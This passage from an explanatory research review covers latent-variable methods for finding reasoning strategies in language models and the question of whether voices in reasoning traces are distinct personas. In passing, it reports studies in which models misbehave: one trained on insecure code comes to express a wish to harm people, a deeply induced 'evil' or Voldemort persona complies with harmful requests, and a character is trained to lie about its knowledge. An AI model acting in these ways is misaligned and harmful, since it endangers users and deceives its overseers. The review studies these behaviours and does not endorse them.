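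Altabaa and Lafferty tested this with a measure they call *analogical consistency*. They drew *z* from the router for one problem and generated a response *Y*, then used the same *z* to generate a response *Y*′ to another problem from the same family. The measure is

consistency = probability that *Y* and *Y*′ use the same strategy

If the generator ignores *z* and uses three strategies equally often, the two responses match by chance one third of the time. A separate measure, *distributional fidelity*, is the share of generated traces that are valid solutions using one of the known strategies.

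They compared the objectives on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, training on all six families at once. The standard objective preserved the base model's ability to write valid solutions, but *z* either had no effect or did not match the strategies. The versions with the new reconstruction term also kept the solutions valid, and the same *z* tended to produce the same strategy across problems. In plots, the encoder's *z* values began as a single overlapping cloud and separated during training into regions for particular tasks and strategies.

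The researchers also ran 504 trials on models trained from random weights, using each family separately and all six together. With all six, the new objective worked reliably when β was small enough.

The best evidence that surprisal weighting helps is that inverting the weights, so that predictable tokens counted most, made the strategies less consistent across problems. The inverted weights were also unequal and had the same scale, so the benefit must depend on which tokens get the extra weight. Across all the objectives, runs with a lower surprisal-weighted loss also tended to have higher consistency, which fits this explanation.

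A generator that always used merge sort would score perfectly on both validity and consistency, despite having lost the other two strategies. A smaller shift could also raise the consistency score. If the shares went from a third each to 80%, 10% and 10%, two samples from a generator that ignored *z* would use the same strategy 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, up from 33%. Training makes losing a strategy unlikely, because the base model's samples include all of them and the generator has to reproduce those samples. Reporting each strategy's share before and after training would show whether the mix had changed.

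Altabaa and Lafferty also report the best run for each objective over several values of β. This treats the objectives equally, but identifying the best run requires the program that recognises strategies. Someone working with ordinary text would have to choose β without that program.

### No common set of strategies

Even on the benchmark, the algorithm did not find one set of strategies that applied to every task. The same region of *z* could correspond to merge sort in a sorting problem and "down first" in a grid problem. When the researchers pooled the tasks, a linear classifier could not separate the strategies using *z* alone, but it could when they also gave it the task each *z* came from. The consistency measure doesn't detect this reuse because it only compares problems from the same family.

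This is partly a result of the tasks, since nothing in a grid path corresponds to merge sort. But adding a list in pairs is a little like merge sort, and two of the families include a left-to-right strategy. A shared code could have given these similar strategies similar values of *z*. So the experiment supports the idea that a model reuses a strategy across sorting problems, but not that it applies a general approach, such as working from the parts to the whole, to many kinds of problem.

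### When does the theory guarantee recovery?

Altabaa and Lafferty also prove a result about when training will recover the true strategies. They treat an encoder as a way of labelling responses, and compare encoders by the score

score(q) = I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) − *A*(q) / (1 − β)

The first term is the *conditional mutual information*, the amount of information the label gives about the response beyond what the problem gives. *A*(q) is the lowest combined penalty for poor fit and complexity that any router and generator can achieve when implementing the labels. β must be below 1, since otherwise the objective would not reward information.

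Label swapping is harmless here too, so the distance between the learned labels *Z* and the true strategies *S* is

d = H(*Z* | *S*) + H(*S* | *Z*)

where H(*Z* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains about *Z* once *S* is known. The distance is zero if each determines the other. The theorem states that if the true strategies score higher than every labelling at a distance of δ or more, then the best solution under the objective is within δ of the true strategies. This is almost immediate, because minimising the objective amounts to maximising the score.

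The difficulty is in showing that the true strategies do score higher. Take the model that answers the 391 question by trial division 70% of the time and by a difference of squares 30% of the time. A label for the method carries 0.88 bits of information. A label for whether the response is longer or shorter than the median carries a full bit, so if both labels are equally cheap to implement, the algorithm will sort the responses by length. With β at 0.1, the strategies win only if labelling by length costs at least 0.9 × 0.12 ≈ 0.11 bits more. (Length can't compete in this way on the benchmark, where the problem and the strategy together fix the trace.)

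Nobody can currently calculate that difference for a real model. The complexity part of *A*(q) is a theoretical stand-in for whatever makes a network and its training favour simple solutions, and Altabaa and Lafferty don't give a way to measure it. The condition also covers every rival labelling, including labellings by length, layout, tone or any combination of them. Researchers would need the true strategy labels to check it directly, and with those labels they would have much less need for the algorithm.

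The complexity penalty is also the only thing that can keep each label's meaning the same across problems. Suppose *z* = 1 means trial division for numbers that end in 1 and a difference of squares for all other numbers, and *z* = 2 means the reverse. These labels carry exactly as much information as labels with a fixed meaning, so the algorithm can rule them out only if it penalizes their greater complexity. Giving complexity more weight helps, but it can also lead the algorithm to choose a router and generator that reproduce the base model less accurately.

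The theorem covers the standard objective with an added penalty for complexity, without the surprisal weights that helped in the experiments. It also assumes that training finds the best solution. Altabaa and Lafferty describe the theory as preliminary and say that its connection to actual training still needs to be worked out.

### Surprise in ordinary text

The benchmark's traces vary in little except strategy, so a surprising token nearly always reflects a choice of strategy. Ordinary reasoning traces also vary in wording, so surprisal weighting might not work as well on them.

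Research on *entropy*, the expected surprisal of the next token, suggests how large the problem is. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens from reasoning traces and called the top 20% by entropy "forking tokens", because they often lead to different branches of reasoning. This gives some support to the idea behind the weights. However, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that although most planning tokens have high entropy, fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning. Most of the others reflected variations in phrasing.

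*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model might write "company" or "company's". The entropy there is high, but the choice hardly affects the reasoning. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) similarly argues that the probabilities at each token combine different kinds of choice. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what entropy captures in a reasoning trace.

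If nine in ten surprising tokens have nothing to do with planning, surprisal weights would still reduce the influence of routine text, but most of the remaining weight would go to those tokens. The greatest risk is probably a consistent writing style, such as formal or chatty, because it affects many surprising tokens and a single *z* could predict them all. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* proposes a better test for real forks, which replaces a token with an alternative and lets the model continue. Weights based on this test might suit ordinary text better but would require far more computing.

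A useful intermediate experiment would be to rewrite the benchmark's traces in several styles, choosing each trace's style independently of its strategy. If *z* varied with the strategy and not the style, we would have a much better reason to try the algorithm on a model's ordinary responses. Altabaa and Lafferty acknowledge that the algorithm's performance on open-ended reasoning is unknown.

### Training strategies into a model

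In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a latent *z* on ordinary mathematics problems to give a model distinct strategies, rather than to find the ones it already has. They put a strategy number in front of each problem and rewarded the model for correct answers and for responses that were more likely under the number used to generate them than on average across all the numbers. For Qwen 2.5-7B, this raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts by an average of 3.4% on grade-school problems, but a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse.

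In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) left the model unchanged and trained only short *prefixes*, which are lists of numbers fed to the model before the problem. A classifier predicted which prefix had produced each response, and training rewarded the prefixes when the prediction was correct. Across three models, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts rose by up to 11.6%.

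These gains show that a latent variable can usefully control a model's responses outside synthetic tasks. They are weak evidence about the model's original mix of strategies, because both methods deliberately change how it responds. Xu and colleagues started their prefixes from GPT-5.4's descriptions of different strategies. The rewards for distinguishable responses also share a weakness with Altabaa and Lafferty's theory. If one strategy number made a model end its solutions with "Done" and another with "Finished", the responses would be easy to tell apart even if their mathematics was identical.

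## Are the perspectives separate personas or modes of one model?

In Altabaa and Lafferty's mixture, the latent variable represents a strategy. In other accounts, it represents a character, and a model's responses differ because it simulates different people. There is good evidence that models can simulate many characters, but a voice in a reasoning trace isn't necessarily one of them.

### Many characters, usually one speaker

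According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the phase in which it learns to predict existing text. This is because predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some grasp of what each person in it wants and believes. Later training on conversations refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and users then mostly interact with it.

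Some of the best evidence comes from narrow training that has broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, slipping insecure code into someone else's project is something a malicious person might do, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad effect disappears. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, taken from a model early in pretraining, still steer it after all its later training.

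This account gives little support to the idea that a trace contains several personas, because only one of the many characters normally speaks. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model concluded in its trace that this was correct, but began its final answer with "No" before reversing itself and apologising. A judge could easily find two voices here. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model was trying to portray a single character but had contradictory expectations about it, namely that the Assistant knows arithmetic and that it says no to simple yes/no questions about sums. They also consider it unclear whether models treat a trace as the Assistant's thinking or as a computation that helps produce the Assistant's behaviour. If models treat it as a computation, this account may not apply to voices in traces.

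They leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. A model might be like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals itself, or it might have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant. It might also have a simple mechanism that switches between characters. They illustrate this last possibility with a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case neither character lies.

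Both models give the same answers to the training questions, though a different question might distinguish them, such as one about both the 2024 Olympics and the 2022 World Cup. A lying Alice could still name the World Cup winner, while Bob could not. But a model that switched back to Alice halfway through its answer would also name the winner.

### A mixture of authors

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a pretrained model as a mixture over the people who might have written the next message. With *c* for the conversation so far, *u* for the next message and *z* for the state of its implied author,

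p(*u* | *c*) = ∫ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) · p(*z* | *c*) d*z*

This is the same mixture formula, with an integral because authors vary continuously. If the conversation gives few clues about the author, *z* could be almost anyone and the possible messages vary widely. A long life story or samples of someone's writing narrow down *z*, which Kang and colleagues call "binding" the model to a persona. A short description narrows it much less. If a prompt specifies only a 40-year-old nurse, one run may give her two children and the next none. Kang and colleagues don't count this as an error, because each run draws a different person who fits the description.

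Training a model to be an assistant reduces this variety, since the personality part of *z* then hardly depends on the conversation. Kang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions. The pretrained models predicted human messages about as well as their own, while the instruction-trained versions predicted their own much better, as we would expect if training had narrowed each to a single voice.

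This is good evidence that later training narrows the mixture, but weaker evidence that a pretrained model works by choosing an author. The formula describes human conversations, which have different authors. A model that predicts these conversations perfectly must have the same response distribution, whatever happens inside it. The approximation also assumes that the training text is representative and that training has converged.

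The formula can't show how many authors a trace has either, because *z* includes emotions, beliefs and goals as well as identity. If *z* changes halfway through, the cause may be a new author or the same author starting to doubt the result.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent characters internally by having three open models play 275 roles, from analyst and librarian to ghost and hive. Each role had five prompts, and each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge checked whether each response expressed the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did. This gave one point per role, or two if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes kept its identity as an AI.

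They analysed these points using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Although the activations have thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction was similar in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other.

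The models' default persona was almost at the consultants' end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was only 0.03 from the edge. On the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either edge. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis*:

axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations in the other roles

Steering along this axis changed how the models presented themselves. When prompted to act as a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen 3 32B replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it instead introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Steering towards the Assistant made models less likely to produce harmful responses when prompted to play a harmful character.

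The axis seems to exist before a model learns to be an assistant. Pretrained models steered towards the Assistant end completed "My job is to" with more descriptions of helpful professions, such as therapist or consultant. A pretrained Gemma model also had nearly the same main directions as its assistant version. This evidence is weaker, because the pretrained model was processing responses written by the assistant version, so the match could partly reflect the shared text.

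This is strong evidence that models represent characters in an organised way, but the researchers assigned all 275 roles. The map shows where a model's activations go when someone asks it to play a ghost, but it doesn't show that a ghost contributes to the model's answer about 391. None of the models had a reasoning mode switched on, so the study also has no reasoning traces to search for voices.

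The default persona was only loosely fixed. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the Assistant end, but they drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, including models with and without reasoning training.

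### Recovering personas that someone assigned

If researchers assign the personas, they can check whether the text reveals them. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network in which five open models wrote posts and comments. Each agent's prompt included a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts by the user it was imitating. A classifier that used a text's words and short strings of letters correctly identified which of 43 personas had written it 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing.

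So the personas left clear traces in the text, but identifying them was much easier than finding personas that nobody assigned. The classifier had a complete list of 43 candidates and thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Someone studying a model's ordinary responses has no labels and doesn't know how many personas there are, or whether there are any.

The personas also included topics. An agent with a biography about platform economics will probably write about that subject, and a classifier can recognise the agent from those words without detecting any personality. The researchers also split the texts at random, so the classifier could be trained on some of an agent's posts and tested on others from the same simulation, perhaps on the same subject.

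A further comparison suggests that topic did much of the work. Roytburg and Ippolito combined all of an agent's posts and tried several ways of representing the text:

| What the classifier used | Correct model (of 5) | Correct persona |
|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 80% | 73% |
| Meaning, first program | 79% | 83% |
| Meaning, second program | 72% | 76% |
| Writing style only | 76% | 22% |

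Using style alone, the classifier could still usually identify the model but was much worse at identifying the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that models differ mostly in style and personas mostly in topic. The voices in a reasoning trace, however, all discuss the same problem. A sceptic and a solver factoring 391 both write about 17 and 23, so topic words can't separate them.

An algorithm without labels might not have found the personas. When the researchers averaged the texts for each model-persona pair, the most similar other pair was the same model with a different persona 92% of the time. Grouping texts by similarity would therefore probably have separated the five models first. Accuracy was also much higher on combined posts than the 32.6% on single texts, so a voice that lasts for one paragraph gives a classifier very little evidence.

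### What would make two perspectives two things?

Philosophers call the problem of deciding which processes belong to the same mind *individuation*. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses this problem for language models. Its criteria are useful even to someone who doubts that models have minds, because anyone who talks about several perspectives needs a way to count them.

On one account, a persona is a stable dispositional profile that can be identified again on other occasions and that makes sense as a character, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. By this definition, a real persona should also have dedicated mechanisms behind it and affect behaviour in many unrelated situations, and a model should tend to settle into it and be hard to shift out of it.

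A role can change how a model speaks without giving it a persona with different dispositions. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona had different dispositions and complied.

The Assistant comes closest to meeting the criteria for a separate persona, since developers deliberately train it to be stable. Another candidate is the "evil" persona that appears after training on insecure code, because different kinds of harmful training lead to very similar directions in the activations. A third is a persona that claims to be conscious, which some users reach through long conversations. There is still limited evidence that these are separate regions with boundaries between them. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the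 user's latest message and less on its earlier position. This is some evidence against personas being very hard to leave, although the latest message also reflects the earlier conversation.

A model could change persona completely and still be the same individual. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an accident drove an iron rod through his brain, but people usually regard him as the same person with a new personality, and he kept his memories. Similarly, a persona that appears midway through a conversation can draw on everything the model computed earlier in it. Someone could therefore hold that each conversation has one mind whose personality may change.

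Beckmann and Butlin consider this view coherent but not the only option. Two alternatives place minds where there are coherent values and traits, but each has an odd consequence. If a new mind begins when the persona changes, it would begin with access to another mind's thoughts. If all appearances of a persona in a model belong to one mind, even in different conversations, that mind would hold contradictory beliefs in two conversations at once.

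### How separate are the mechanisms?

If personas counted as separate only when each had a completely separate mechanism, probably none would qualify. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations which tasks it prefers as the Assistant. They then applied the probe to the same model under other personas. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. The second correlation is weak, but a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one.

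Steering provided more convincing evidence. In Gemma-3-27B, adding the probe's direction at one task and subtracting it at another changed the model's chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six other personas. The personas therefore seem to share part of a preference mechanism but use it to prefer different things. The sharing was incomplete, because each probe was somewhat biased towards the persona it came from.

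Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a similar overlap using sparse autoencoder features in a small Gemma model. They compared the default Assistant with four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. At the three layers they examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-play personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. They conclude that the personas keep a core of the Assistant's features rather than being independent alternatives to it.

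The contrast with stories is less clear than it appears from these numbers. The Assistant and the role-play personas replied to mostly the same messages, while the stories came from a different kind of request, so some of the shared features may reflect the conversation and not the speaker. The researchers also discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, which removed much of what all the speakers might have had in common.

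The Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes in another voice. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Differently named speakers in a text can therefore reflect the same set of preferences.

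### A critic who appears for one paragraph

Suppose a model divides 391 by 7, 11 and 13 in its reasoning trace and writes that 391 is prime. In the next paragraph, it writes "Wait, I stopped too early", divides 391 by 17 and gets 23. It then corrects its answer to composite. An LLM judge might well assign the paragraph beginning "Wait" to a sceptical critic.

This critic would count as a persona only if it returned in other traces. The label "sceptical" is too general to identify it, since nearly any paragraph that checks something would match. Traits unrelated to checking would be better evidence, for example if the voice that doubts divisions also preferred geometric arguments and cautious advice across many problems and the other voices did not.

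The critic doesn't have clearly different beliefs either. When it corrects a mistake, the correction carries through the rest of the trace, as when one person changes their mind. There is also no good evidence that the critic has its own mechanism. Herrmann and colleagues found directions for solving and verifying, but these overlapped strongly and matched the text only weakly.

The critic can be explained more simply as a function within one process. One person can add up a bill and then check the total, and a model can likewise generate a solution and then check it. This explains the example without assuming another character, so it is the better description unless there is evidence of one. It also fits Herrmann and colleagues' eight roles, which are steps in solving a problem, whereas Lu and colleagues' roles are kinds of character.

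But the simpler description, one persona with two modes, could still be wrong, and a lack of evidence for separate personas isn't enough to support it. Its supporters should show that preferences, knowledge and values stay the same when the voice changes, using a measurement sensitive enough to detect a real change of persona. Gilg and colleagues' probe might be suitable, because its relative scores for harmful and harmless tasks reversed when Gemma took on the evil persona. Researchers could apply it to passages by the critic and the solver. If the readings differed no more than those from two ordinary paragraphs by the same voice, that would be good evidence for a single persona.

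Supporters of separate personas would need to find differences between the voices that go beyond checking and reappear when the same voice returns. They could also test whether each voice has its own continuity. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had begun describing itself as conscious. They altered only the activations stored from the model's own earlier turns, moving them towards the Assistant persona. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a language model. The model had evidently been using its past activations to continue the persona.

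A similar experiment could alter the activations stored from the critic's earlier paragraphs. If only the critic's later paragraphs changed, the critic would have a continuity that the solver lacked. If the solver's later paragraphs changed just as much, the result would favour a single process that sometimes checks its work.
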